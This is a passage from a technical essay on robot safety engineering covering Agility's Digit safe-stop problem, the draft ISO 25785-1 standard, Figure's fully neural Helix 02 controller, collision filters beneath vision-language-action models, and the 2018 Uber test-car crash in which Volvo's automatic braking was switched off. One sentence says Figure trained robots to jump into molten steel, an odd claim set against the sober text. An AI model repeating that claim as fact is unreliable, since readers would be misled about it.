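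Whether Digit can sit down depends on its surroundings and its load. There may be no room to sit on a staircase or beside a conveyor. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kilograms, and holding that weight 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass would move the combined centre of mass forward by 6 centimetres, half of the 12 centimetres in the example. The stop routine has to allow for the load or put it down first. Dropping the load would create another hazard.

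### The safety function grows

Under Lundteigen's rule, a control function falls under the safety standards if safety depends on it all the time, and a humanoid's balance control meets that condition. For the arm, an assessor examines the scanner, the safety controller, safe torque off and the brakes. For a humanoid that has to sit down, the assessor must also examine the sensors that measure its lean and joint positions, the balance software, the computer that runs it, the drives' ability to produce torque and the battery.

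These parts are harder to make safe than a power cut. A broken wire or a flat battery removes torque just as a stop command does, which suits an arm but prevents a humanoid from sitting down. A broken emergency stop on an arm does no harm until somebody needs it, whereas a failed balance controller can make a humanoid fall immediately. If that controller fails once in 1,000 hours and nothing else catches the robot, it will fall a thousand times more often than the upper limit for PL d allows.

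The planner can stay outside the safety function because it does not control balance, but its choices can still determine whether the stop works. If it sends Digit up a staircase or has it hold a heavy bin overhead, the robot may not be able to sit down. The bounded actions therefore have to exclude floors, loads and postures where engineers have not shown that the stop works, and something other than the planner has to enforce those limits.

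In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which makes robot safety controllers, argues that current safety layers have too little information about a robot's state, surroundings and goals. They therefore act on worst-case assumptions and stop the robot too abruptly. Cutting power to a walking humanoid can indeed make the danger worse. But an assessor has to examine every input to a safety decision, and if the robot's goals come from the planner, using them makes the planner part of the safety function. Measured lean, speed and load would allow many of the gentler responses he wants without using the planner.

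### Wheels, lighter bodies, fall zones and backups

A wheeled base removes much of the problem. Dexmate, a San Francisco Bay Area company, puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps their centre of mass low. A robot begins to tip when it brakes harder than *g·d/h*, where *d* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its support and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. A wheeled robot with a centre of mass 40 centimetres high and 30 centimetres from the edge can brake at up to 7.4 metres per second squared without tipping. The limit for the humanoid in the example is 1.3 metres per second squared.

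Yuzhe Qin, a co-founder of Dexmate, told the same reporter that the company's robot "will not fall". That claim can hold only within limits on load, reach and slope, because a heavy object at the end of a long arm moves the centre of mass outwards. The robot's wheeled base also cannot climb stairs. Wheels do not prevent a fall if the robot has to balance on two of them. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, which excludes those that balance.

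A lighter body reduces the energy of a fall much more than the speed. A pole weighing 30 kilograms and 1.2 metres tall would release about 180 joules, but its top would still hit the ground at 5.9 metres per second. Light robots also carry less. Digit has become heavier, from about 65 kilograms in an earlier version to 129 kilograms.

Neura Robotics, a German company, tries to control how its robot falls instead. Its founder, David Reger, says that the company's 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. This could keep the fall within a small area, but Reger's example of a fault is a knee that stops responding, and a robot with that fault may not fold as planned.

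Synapticon would keep people outside the area a falling robot can reach. It adds a fall distance to the separation formula used for the industrial arm. Using Digit 5's height as the fall distance increases the arm's 1.09 metres to 2.90 metres. If the robot also takes two seconds to sit down, compared with 0.3 seconds for the arm to stop, a person can walk 2.72 metres further in the extra 1.7 seconds. That brings the total to 5.62 metres, even if the other terms stay the same. A circle of that radius covers 99 square metres, while the enclosure Diez wants to remove covers about 18. Fall zones save space only if the balance control is reliable enough that assessors don't have to assume the robot will fall during every stop.

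A backup controller could provide that reliability without the main one having to be certified. Suppose the main controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails to seat the robot in one of every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the robot falls once in a million hours. Some failures would not be independent, because a flat battery or a broken knee would make both controllers fail.

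Nesti and colleagues' pendulum used a backup of this kind, but a humanoid has dozens of joints and changing contact with the floor, which makes the states from which the backup is certain to work much harder to calculate. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviews 121 studies and lists fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls among recent research trends.

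Synapticon says its Safe Active Damping function keeps the robot upright instead of shutting it down. A simpler measure is to connect each motor's windings together, which makes the motor resist turning even without a battery. The legs would then give way more slowly, though the robot could still topple.

### The standard in preparation

No published ISO safety standard covers robots like Digit. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO defines its scope as industrial mobile robots, with any number of legs, wheels or arms, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

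The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not cover robots whose human operator has sole control of speed and direction, or hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal. Part 2, on integration, will follow separately.

ISO approved the project in May 2025. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they aimed to publish around May 2028. According to Tech Briefs (2025), the US delegation's leaders include Franklin, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and project leader Kevin Reese of Agility. Agility is helping to write the rules for its own product, which is normal for a consensus standard. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by working group member Novanta, describes the aim as defining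 safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

The text is now a committee draft under review, and ISO's member countries still have to vote on it. European standards bodies began work on adopting it in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

Other standards are arriving sooner but mostly measure performance. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require a humanoid to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot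 in the earlier example must step 15 centimetres ahead to stop, half as far as at 1 metre per second. The lower speed makes stopping easier but does not prevent a fall if the robot loses power.

### What outside bodies have assessed

Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a manufacturer can have components and individual safety functions certified under general standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and have an outside laboratory inspect a particular installation. Digit passed such an inspection at one online retailer's warehouse, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*. The laboratory is one of those that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises for product testing. The result applies only to that installation, so it does not establish that Digit can work safely without barriers elsewhere.

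NVIDIA makes the IGX Thor computer in Digit 5 and lists an inspection report on it by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced that it and Agility would check Digit's safety software against the general standards "before final third-party certification". Synapticon's white paper summary calls its system "certifiable", but Synapticon's *Innovation Submission*, an entry for an industry award, refers to "certified" tiers.

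| Subject | Claim | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Digit at one warehouse | safe enough for that installation | passed a field inspection |
| Digit's onboard safety controller | provides functions at PL d | company statement only |
| IGX Thor computer | suitable for safety-related systems | TÜV Rheinland inspection report |
| Digit 5 as a whole | can share a floor with people | certification still planned |
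| Synapticon's safety system | PL e and PL d | unclear from the company's two descriptions |

Agility expects Digit 5 to have a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. In March 2026, Agility still promised to deliver a humanoid that could share space with people that year. It now plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of 2027, several months before ISO expects to publish the standard. The first customers will therefore have to judge from Agility's own test results whether the robot can sit down safely on their floors and with their loads.

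## Figure's Helix 02: a neural network that commands the joints

Digit can stop safely only while its balance control keeps working. Figure AI uses a neural network to balance its own humanoids. Their control system, Helix 02, released in January 2026, uses neural networks for every step from camera images to joint commands.

### Three layers of networks

Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* divides the system into three layers:

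| Layer | Input | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | the scene and a spoken or written instruction | a goal, encoded as numbers | not published |
| System 1 | that goal, head and palm cameras, touch sensors, joint positions | target positions for every joint | 200 Hz |
| System 0 | those targets, the state of the joints and the motion of the body | commands to the actuators | 1,000 Hz |

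System 2 acts as the planner. It sends its goals as lists of numbers that a person cannot read, so other software has no named request to check. System 0 keeps the robot upright and sends five commands for every new set of targets from System 1. System 0 has 10 million parameters and learned entirely in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

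In a four-minute demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands were full. In other demonstrations, it picked a single pill out of a box and pushed 5 millilitres out of a syringe.

All these numbers come from Figure itself. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the company published neither an error rate nor the number of attempts behind the film, and the dishes were plastic. Figure did give a count for the successor model, Helix 2.5. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports that it completed 237 of 420 attempts (56 percent) at collecting toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A half-made bed counted as a failure. Because the count measures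 only finished chores, it doesn't show how many of the other 183 attempts were dangerous rather than merely incomplete.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a comparable model from Google DeepMind, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls entire humanoids. Under its control, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. The model also controls a hand with 22 independent movements well enough to tie knots. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster. The announcement gives no control rates, and Google offers the model only to early-access partners. Unlike Figure, Google keeps a separate planner, ER 2, which calls the VLA as a tool.

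### How a VLA produces movement

The best-documented example is π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that researchers often use in safety tests. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, describes how it works. The model first encodes the camera images and the instruction. It then fills a block of ten future movements with random numbers and improves the whole block in ten steps:

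A ← A + v(A, o) / 10

Here A is the block of movements, o is the encoded images and instruction, and v is the correction that the network calculates at each step. After the tenth step, the random numbers have become a smooth motion similar to the motions in the training data.

Each movement in the block shifts and rotates the gripper slightly, and an ordinary controller computes the joint motions. System 1 of Helix 02 produces the joint targets itself, without that controller.

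At 20 movements a second, a block of 10 movements lasts half a second. π0.5 receives no new information about the scene during that time, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 80 centimetres. Agarwal reduced the time needed to calculate the next block on a laptop's graphics processor from 343 milliseconds to 177.

What the model avoids depends on its training. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations in which a person steered an arm to put a banana in a bowl. On a cluttered table, the arm still delivered the banana but hit several objects on the way. The model's input does not mark which space is free.

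### The case against fixed skills

Figure objects to separate skills mainly because a humanoid's arms and legs constantly affect each other. Lifting a plate shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Conventional software handles this by having the robot walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp and walk again in separate steps. Figure calls the handoffs between these steps slow and brittle.

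A list of actions also works poorly for the drawer. An ordinary `close_drawer` would require a free hand. A developer could add `close_drawer_with_hip`, but the right motion depends on the weight of the plates, the position of the feet and the stiffness of the drawer. Twenty arm actions and ten leg actions make 200 combinations, even before anyone sets a parameter. Contact is even harder to handle this way, because the force needed to push a syringe plunger changes during the push and the fingers have to respond to touch within milliseconds.

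These arguments are strong against fixed motions but much weaker against named requests. Figure's examples of System 2 requests include "Carry the bowls to the counter", which would make a good bounded action. A developer could restrict System 2 to an approved list of such requests and leave the movement to the lower networks, though Figure does not describe any such list. Google's arrangement, with ER 2 above a VLA, is close to this design.

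### The case for code that people can read

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) calls VLAs unconstrained black boxes that lack the formal guarantees real environments require. When a robot with hand-written balance code falls, an engineer can trace the fall to a line of code, fix it and retest that part. If a neural network controls the robot's balance, the engineer retrains it, and the new version may behave differently in situations unrelated to the fall.

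The C++ that Figure removed was not short fixed code, though. It would fill about 2,190 pages at 50 lines a page, and Figure does not claim that anyone had verified it. Removing such code from a wheeled robot would matter little for certification as long as a small separate controller could still stop the machine. It matters more on a humanoid, which has to keep its balance to stop safely.

System 0 should be easier to analyse than System 1 because its inputs are the body's measurements and include no images, but Figure has published no such analysis. Simulation can't replace it. Supporting a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours requires three million hours of operation. Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, which would accumulate that total in 15 hours at normal speed. But the result would apply only to the simulator. If the simulator models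 a wet floor wrongly, every environment contains the same mistake.

### What can still lie below the network

Drive firmware still turns each actuator command into motor current. Engineers can build limits into that firmware or the robot's mechanics that apply regardless of what the network outputs.

**Current and torque limits.** A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so capping the current caps how hard the joint can push. Suppose a cap of 60 newton-metres at the shoulder and an arm 60 centimetres long. The hand can then push with at most 100 newtons, which may keep it from crushing someone against a wall. The same 100 newtons can accelerate a hand with an effective mass of 3 kilograms to 2 metres per second within 6 centimetres. In a simple model of a collision, the peak force is

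F = v·√(k·m)

where *v* is the speed, *m* the moving mass and *k* the stiffness of the contact. With a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre, for a hard surface against bone, the blow peaks at about 1,340 newtons. The torque cap has hardly any effect on that. In the legs, a cap low enough to make a kick harmless would probably leave too little torque for balance.

If a safety controller uses **safely limited speed** to keep the hand to half a metre per second, the same blow peaks at about 335 newtons, a quarter as much. The limit doesn't protect against a slow squeeze, a hot pan or a knife in the robot's hand. A walking humanoid that exceeds the limit also has to come to a controlled stop rather than have its power cut.

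**Safe torque off (STO)** removes torque from a joint so that it cannot keep pushing or start unexpectedly. But an arm that is already swinging keeps its momentum, and friction in the gears may hold a trapped finger even without power. Designers could remove torque from the arms alone and leave the legs working, but the balance control would have to compensate for two limp arms.

**Mechanical limits.** End stops prevent a joint from bending too far, and covers keep fingers out of gaps. Padding reduces the peak force of a contact, halving it if the stiffness drops to a quarter. However, padding only helps on the parts it covers, and end stops do not prevent an impact within the joint's normal range.

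A movement can stay within all of these limits and still be a mistake, such as when a robot pushes 10 millilitres out of the syringe instead of 5. Figure provided an extreme example when it retired its previous model. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), engineers trained a network to make the robots jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. Any limits still active below that network did not prevent the jump.

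### What Figure has disclosed

*Introducing Helix 02* says that System 0 executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", but it mentions no torque limit, safely limited speed, STO or emergency stop. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03*, the robot that runs Helix 02 has foam at places where it could pinch someone, a soft textile covering and 9 percent less mass than its predecessor. In the collision formula, 9 percent less moving mass lowers the peak force by about 5 percent. The battery has passed UN38.3, a set of transport tests for lithium batteries that does not cover how the robot moves.

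Figure has also announced plans to have its robot's functional safety controls certified, and heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the company was setting up a safety centre. A buyer can't learn from either source which safety functions the current robot has or how reliable they are.

The robot may well have some of them. Almost any motor drive limits its current, if only to keep the motor from overheating, but a limit set for that purpose can be far too high to protect a person.

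A lawsuit makes the missing information more important. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) summarises a former engineer's claim that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a post on a personal blog, lists further allegations that the older F.02 produced impact forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold in tests, and that Figure abandoned a certification for its emergency stop. These are one side's allegations, and they concern a model that Figure has since retired. Published force measurements for the new robot would answer them better than descriptions of its foam.

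### Filters between the network and the arm

Researchers have also begun to put monitors directly beneath VLAs. *VLSA* (2025) introduced a filter called AEGIS, which it presents as the first to combine a VLA with control barrier functions, which increasingly restrict a robot's commands as it nears an obstacle. A vision-language model names the most dangerous object, a detector finds it, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter, which requires no retraining, then changes any movement that would take the gripper into that ellipsoid.

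AEGIS protects only the gripper and measures the object only once, at the start. Agarwal's filter also protects the wrist and forearm, and it follows the object as it moves by tracking small patches of the camera image. In simulated tests with π0.5, the arm disturbed the object in 27.3 percent of runs, down from 65.6 percent. On a small physical arm, contacts occurred in 3 of 16 runs, down from 11, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11. With so few runs, the drop in completed tasks could be due to chance.

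Park and colleagues use the VLA itself to identify obstacles. Numerical weights inside the network determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next movement. A small group of these weights reliably indicates which object the arm is about to grasp, so the filter exempts that object and treats all others as obstacles. Reading the weights takes less than a millisecond, which lets the filter update its list of obstacles at every step. However, the filter is not independent of the VLA, so if the VLA mistakes someone's hand for the object it should grasp, the filter exempts the hand.

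Wilkinson and colleagues' system, VLPSA, protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation to calculate a function *h* that is zero on every surface and positive in between. The same equation describes the shape of a stretched sheet held down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. Between two walls one metre apart, for example, *h* could be x(1 − x), where x is the distance in metres from the left wall. As with the wheeled robot braking near a wall, *h* may fall no faster than α·h. If α is 1 per second, a point 10 centimetres from one wall may approach it at no more than 11 centimetres per second. VLPSA applies this rule to hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, 150 times a second on the real robot.

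The simulated results below all use π0.5. Park and colleagues' results are averages over their four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Filter | Protects | Collisions, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | gripper, wrist, forearm | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues | gripper | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

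The rows can't be used to rank the filters, because the tests define collisions differently and the last one used stationary obstacles. But every filter removed more than half of the collisions, and overall task completion fell little or not at all. In one group of VLPSA's tests, however, completion fell from 49.5 to 39 percent, partly because the VLA kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. VLPSA's collision rate was much higher, at 23.3 percent, when it did not protect the held object.

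Even a collision rate of 8.8 percent means about one collision in every eleven runs, or one every six minutes if a run lasts half a minute. This isn't a dangerous-failure rate, because most of these collisions would hurt nobody and the test scenes put obstacles in the way on purpose. But it is so far from one failure in a million hours that none of these filters could be a person's only protection.

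### What a filter has to perceive

These filters are mathematically guaranteed to prevent collisions, but only under conditions that the tests did not fully meet. VLPSA's guarantee requires the map to contain every obstacle at its full size or larger, but the map omits objects hidden behind others. The held object must not slip far in the gripper, and nothing may approach faster than the sensors can update or the arm can move away. The system also has to know which objects the arm may touch, because it deletes those from the map.

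Agarwal's guarantee applies to a stationary object whose position and shape the filter knows exactly. To measure the effect of imperfect perception, Agarwal gave the filter the object's true shape and motion in one of the tests with moving objects. The collision rate fell only from 22.4 to 18.4 percent, so most collisions had other causes. For instance, the filter only approximates the arm's motion and doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm. When it finds no safe movement, it carries out the VLA's original command. The filter from Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop instead, which is better for an arm with a fixed base.

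Perception also has to be recent. Recognising what an object is takes longer than measuring where it is, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which a slow model checks the scene about once a second beside a fast geometric filter. Suppose the slow model has just identified a box, and the arm may pass within 5 centimetres of it. If a hand then takes the box's place, the filter will keep only 5 centimetres from the hand until the next check. A designer can let the margin grow with the age *t* of the last answer, in seconds:

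margin = 15 − 10·e^(−t) centimetres

The margin is 5 centimetres for a fresh answer, 8.9 after half a second and 13.6 after two seconds. The answer's age has to be measured from when the camera takes the picture, so if the model needs a second to answer, the margin should begin at 11.3 centimetres. A hand that appears just after the picture is taken still gets too little room at first, so the filter also needs a fast sensor that reacts to anything that moves.

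VLPSA's proof assumes that the arm accurately follows the speeds the filter permits. On an arm with a fixed base, the manufacturer's controller ensures this. If the filter were moved to Helix 02, the guarantee would depend on System 0, a neural network below the filter that may have to swing an arm to keep the robot from falling.

### Where the boundary is now

Helix 02 has no division between an AI planner and conventional motion software, because networks do both jobs. A boundary is still possible lower down, between System 0 and the drives, where firmware and safety controllers can limit current and speed or remove torque. Gemini Robotics 2 could also have a boundary there, and it keeps one higher up, between ER 2 and the VLA. Parada says that Google combines its AI safeguards with traditional physical safety measures but does not list them.

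The split has therefore moved lower, where it protects against less. Software that receives `fetch(knife)` can refuse it, but a drive that receives a current for the elbow can't detect that the hand is holding a knife. Figure's robot could have safety functions at this lower boundary, but a buyer would have to ask which ones are there, at what performance level, and what the robot does if one triggers mid-step.

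## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: a built-in safety function switched off

An integrator can switch off a machine's working protective functions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic braking at the factory, but those functions were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

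The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed it from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system did the work of a robot's planner and motion software, while Volvo's braking could have acted as a separate layer below it.

### From detection to impact

Uber's system used a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

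| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | stationary |
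| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency but delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

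The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, and the car "treated her as a brand new object", in the words of IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Without a position history, the software predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. After briefly tracking a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

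A simple monitor that tracked positions and ignored classifications could have predicted the collision earlier, because two positions a second apart would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace. Such a monitor would also have reacted to many harmless objects.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

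If the danger remained, the system braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

At 43 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in one second. Removing the delay alone would not have let the car reach full braking before it hit Herzberg, because only 1.2 seconds remained and braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared.

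After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed, so that full braking develops in 0.35 seconds. About 22 metres remained when the system registered the emergency, so with these changes the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 23 mph, with about a third of the energy. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes an engineer, Dr. Humphreys, who similarly calculated that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car to 24 mph.

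### What Volvo's braking might have done

Volvo sold its collision warning and automatic braking under the name City Safety. For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In the simulation, City Safety detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it.

The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, even with no response from the driver, because braking gave her time to move out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

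City Safety would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system registered the emergency, so much of its advantage would have come from braking hard immediately. Its warning could also have helped, since it would have sounded about 1.5 seconds before the operator looked up from her phone.

These results may be optimistic because Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The crash was also at the edge of what City Safety could handle. The system's pedestrian braking worked up to 43 mph and could reduce the speed by at most 28 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the braking would have started.

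Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concludes that City Safety "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

### Two controllers and one brake

Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for not running their systems together, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo therefore gave Uber access to City Safety so that City Safety would switch off automatically when Uber's system took over.

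Early reports were less clear about why Uber disabled Volvo's braking. Fortune (2018), citing the preliminary investigation, reported that the aim was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report attributes the one-second delay in Uber's own software to concern about false alarms, and the disabling of Volvo's City Safety to radar and brake-module problems.

The same conflict can arise in any robot whose planner and protective function share a brake or motor. Designers need an arbitration rule to determine which command the machine follows:

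| Rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one controller is active | the commands cannot conflict | the other controller gives no protection |
| The stronger braking request wins | neither controller can cancel the other's braking | a false alarm from either one brakes the machine |
| Both controllers must request braking | few false alarms | a missed detection by either one prevents braking |
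| The protective function takes full control | one controller handles the whole response | it must also steer or balance, and later hand control back |
| Priority depends on the situation | the response can suit each case | there are more cases to test, and a wrong choice can block a needed stop |

Suppose each of two controllers misses one emergency in ten and raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles, and their errors are independent. If the car follows the stronger braking request, it fails to brake in only one of every 100 emergencies, but it brakes needlessly about once every 500 miles. If it brakes only when both controllers request it, false alarms almost disappear, but it fails to brake in 19 of every 100 emergencies. In practice, darkness or heavy rain can make both controllers miss the same emergency.

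Taking the stronger braking request is a good rule when braking is always the safer response, but it can interfere with steering. A tyre has limited grip to share between braking and turning. Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on the road in Tempe. In a simple model of tyre grip, braking at 7 leaves 5.7 metres per second squared for turning, while braking at 9 leaves almost nothing. If one controller is steering around a person and the other suddenly brakes fully, the car may do neither well. For a walking humanoid, obeying the strongest stop request may even cause a fall.

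A verified backup that takes full control, like the F-16's, avoids mixing the commands. City Safety could not have served as such a backup because it could brake but not drive the car along its route.

Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed on a priority rule for the brakes. The NTSB says only that priority depends "on the specific circumstance at that time", so outsiders cannot judge how well the rule works. But such a quick fix suggests that keeping City Safety on had been a solvable engineering problem.

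### Why false alarms put safeguards at risk

A protective function that never brakes needlessly will probably brake too late in some emergencies. Suppose a needless hard stop does one unit of harm and failing to brake for a person does 100. If *p* is the probability that a person is really in danger, braking causes less expected harm when

100·p > 1 − p, so p > 1/101

The function should therefore brake when the danger is only about 1 percent likely. At that threshold, about 99 out of 100 stops are unnecessary, even though braking is the right choice.

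Engineers and passengers experience all of these false alarms, while a real emergency may not occur for years. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A developer can then easily come to see the protective function as the main problem and add a delay, raise the threshold or turn it off.

Unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

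Uber could have had the car brake moderately while its software checked the hazard. Braking at 3 metres per second squared for one second takes almost 7 mph off a car's speed and is much less violent than an emergency stop. Driving more slowly also helps, because the car can wait longer before it has to brake hard. After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph. A car's braking distance at that speed is less than a third of its braking distance at 45 mph, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

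### The operator and the company

Volvo built City Safety to assist a human driver who remained responsible for the car, not to protect people from an automated driver. Uber officials made a similar point in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) when they explained why they had turned City Safety off. The car had no safety-rated layer designed for Uber's system, so the crash does not show that such a layer failed.

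The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

Uber had made the operator its main protection in an emergency, even though people are very bad at watching for rare failures in automation. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators, and Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB treats these weaknesses in safety management as contributing causes. It also cites Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs,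 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Leaving City Safety on would not have corrected these failures. But City Safety did not depend on the operator's attention or on Uber's classification of the pedestrian, so it could have helped when both failed.

### What a component certificate would have missed

Federal law did not require City Safety in 2018, so turning it off broke no federal vehicle safety standard. If an assessor had certified it to PL d, the certificate would have been evidence of how reliably it could detect a danger and apply the brakes while it was on, but not that it would stay on after Uber installed another driving system.

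A dangerous-failure rate would not have revealed the problem either, because it covers component faults, and City Safety switched off because Volvo and Uber had arranged for it to do so. The car would have lacked City Safety's automatic protection even if every component had met its specification.

The integrator therefore has to test the complete machine in the mode it will operate in. For the Volvo, engineers could have put Uber's system in control on a closed track, prevented that system from braking, and checked whether City Safety still stopped the car for a dummy. They would have needed to repeat the test after any change that could affect the brakes or sensors.

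An interlock could also have prevented Uber's system from driving unless City Safety reported that it was active. The test car already had similar restrictions, since Uber's system could engage only on a mapped route and disengaged if the operator unfastened the seat belt. The interlock would check only City Safety's reported status, so engineers would still need the track test to find out whether the brakes respond.

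US rules now address part of this gap. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out a new standard, FMVSS 127, which requires collision warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that businesses altering or repairing vehicles must not make them violate the standard. That restriction is relevant to the Tempe crash, where a modification made after manufacture removed the protection. The standard originally gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and further government action have left its timing and final form uncertain.

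## Household robots: permitted actions that add up to a dangerous plan

Volvo's automatic braking might have helped in Tempe because sensors can detect a person in the road. But a household robot can cause harm without hitting anyone, by carrying out permitted actions that are dangerous in combination.

### A sealed jar in a microwave

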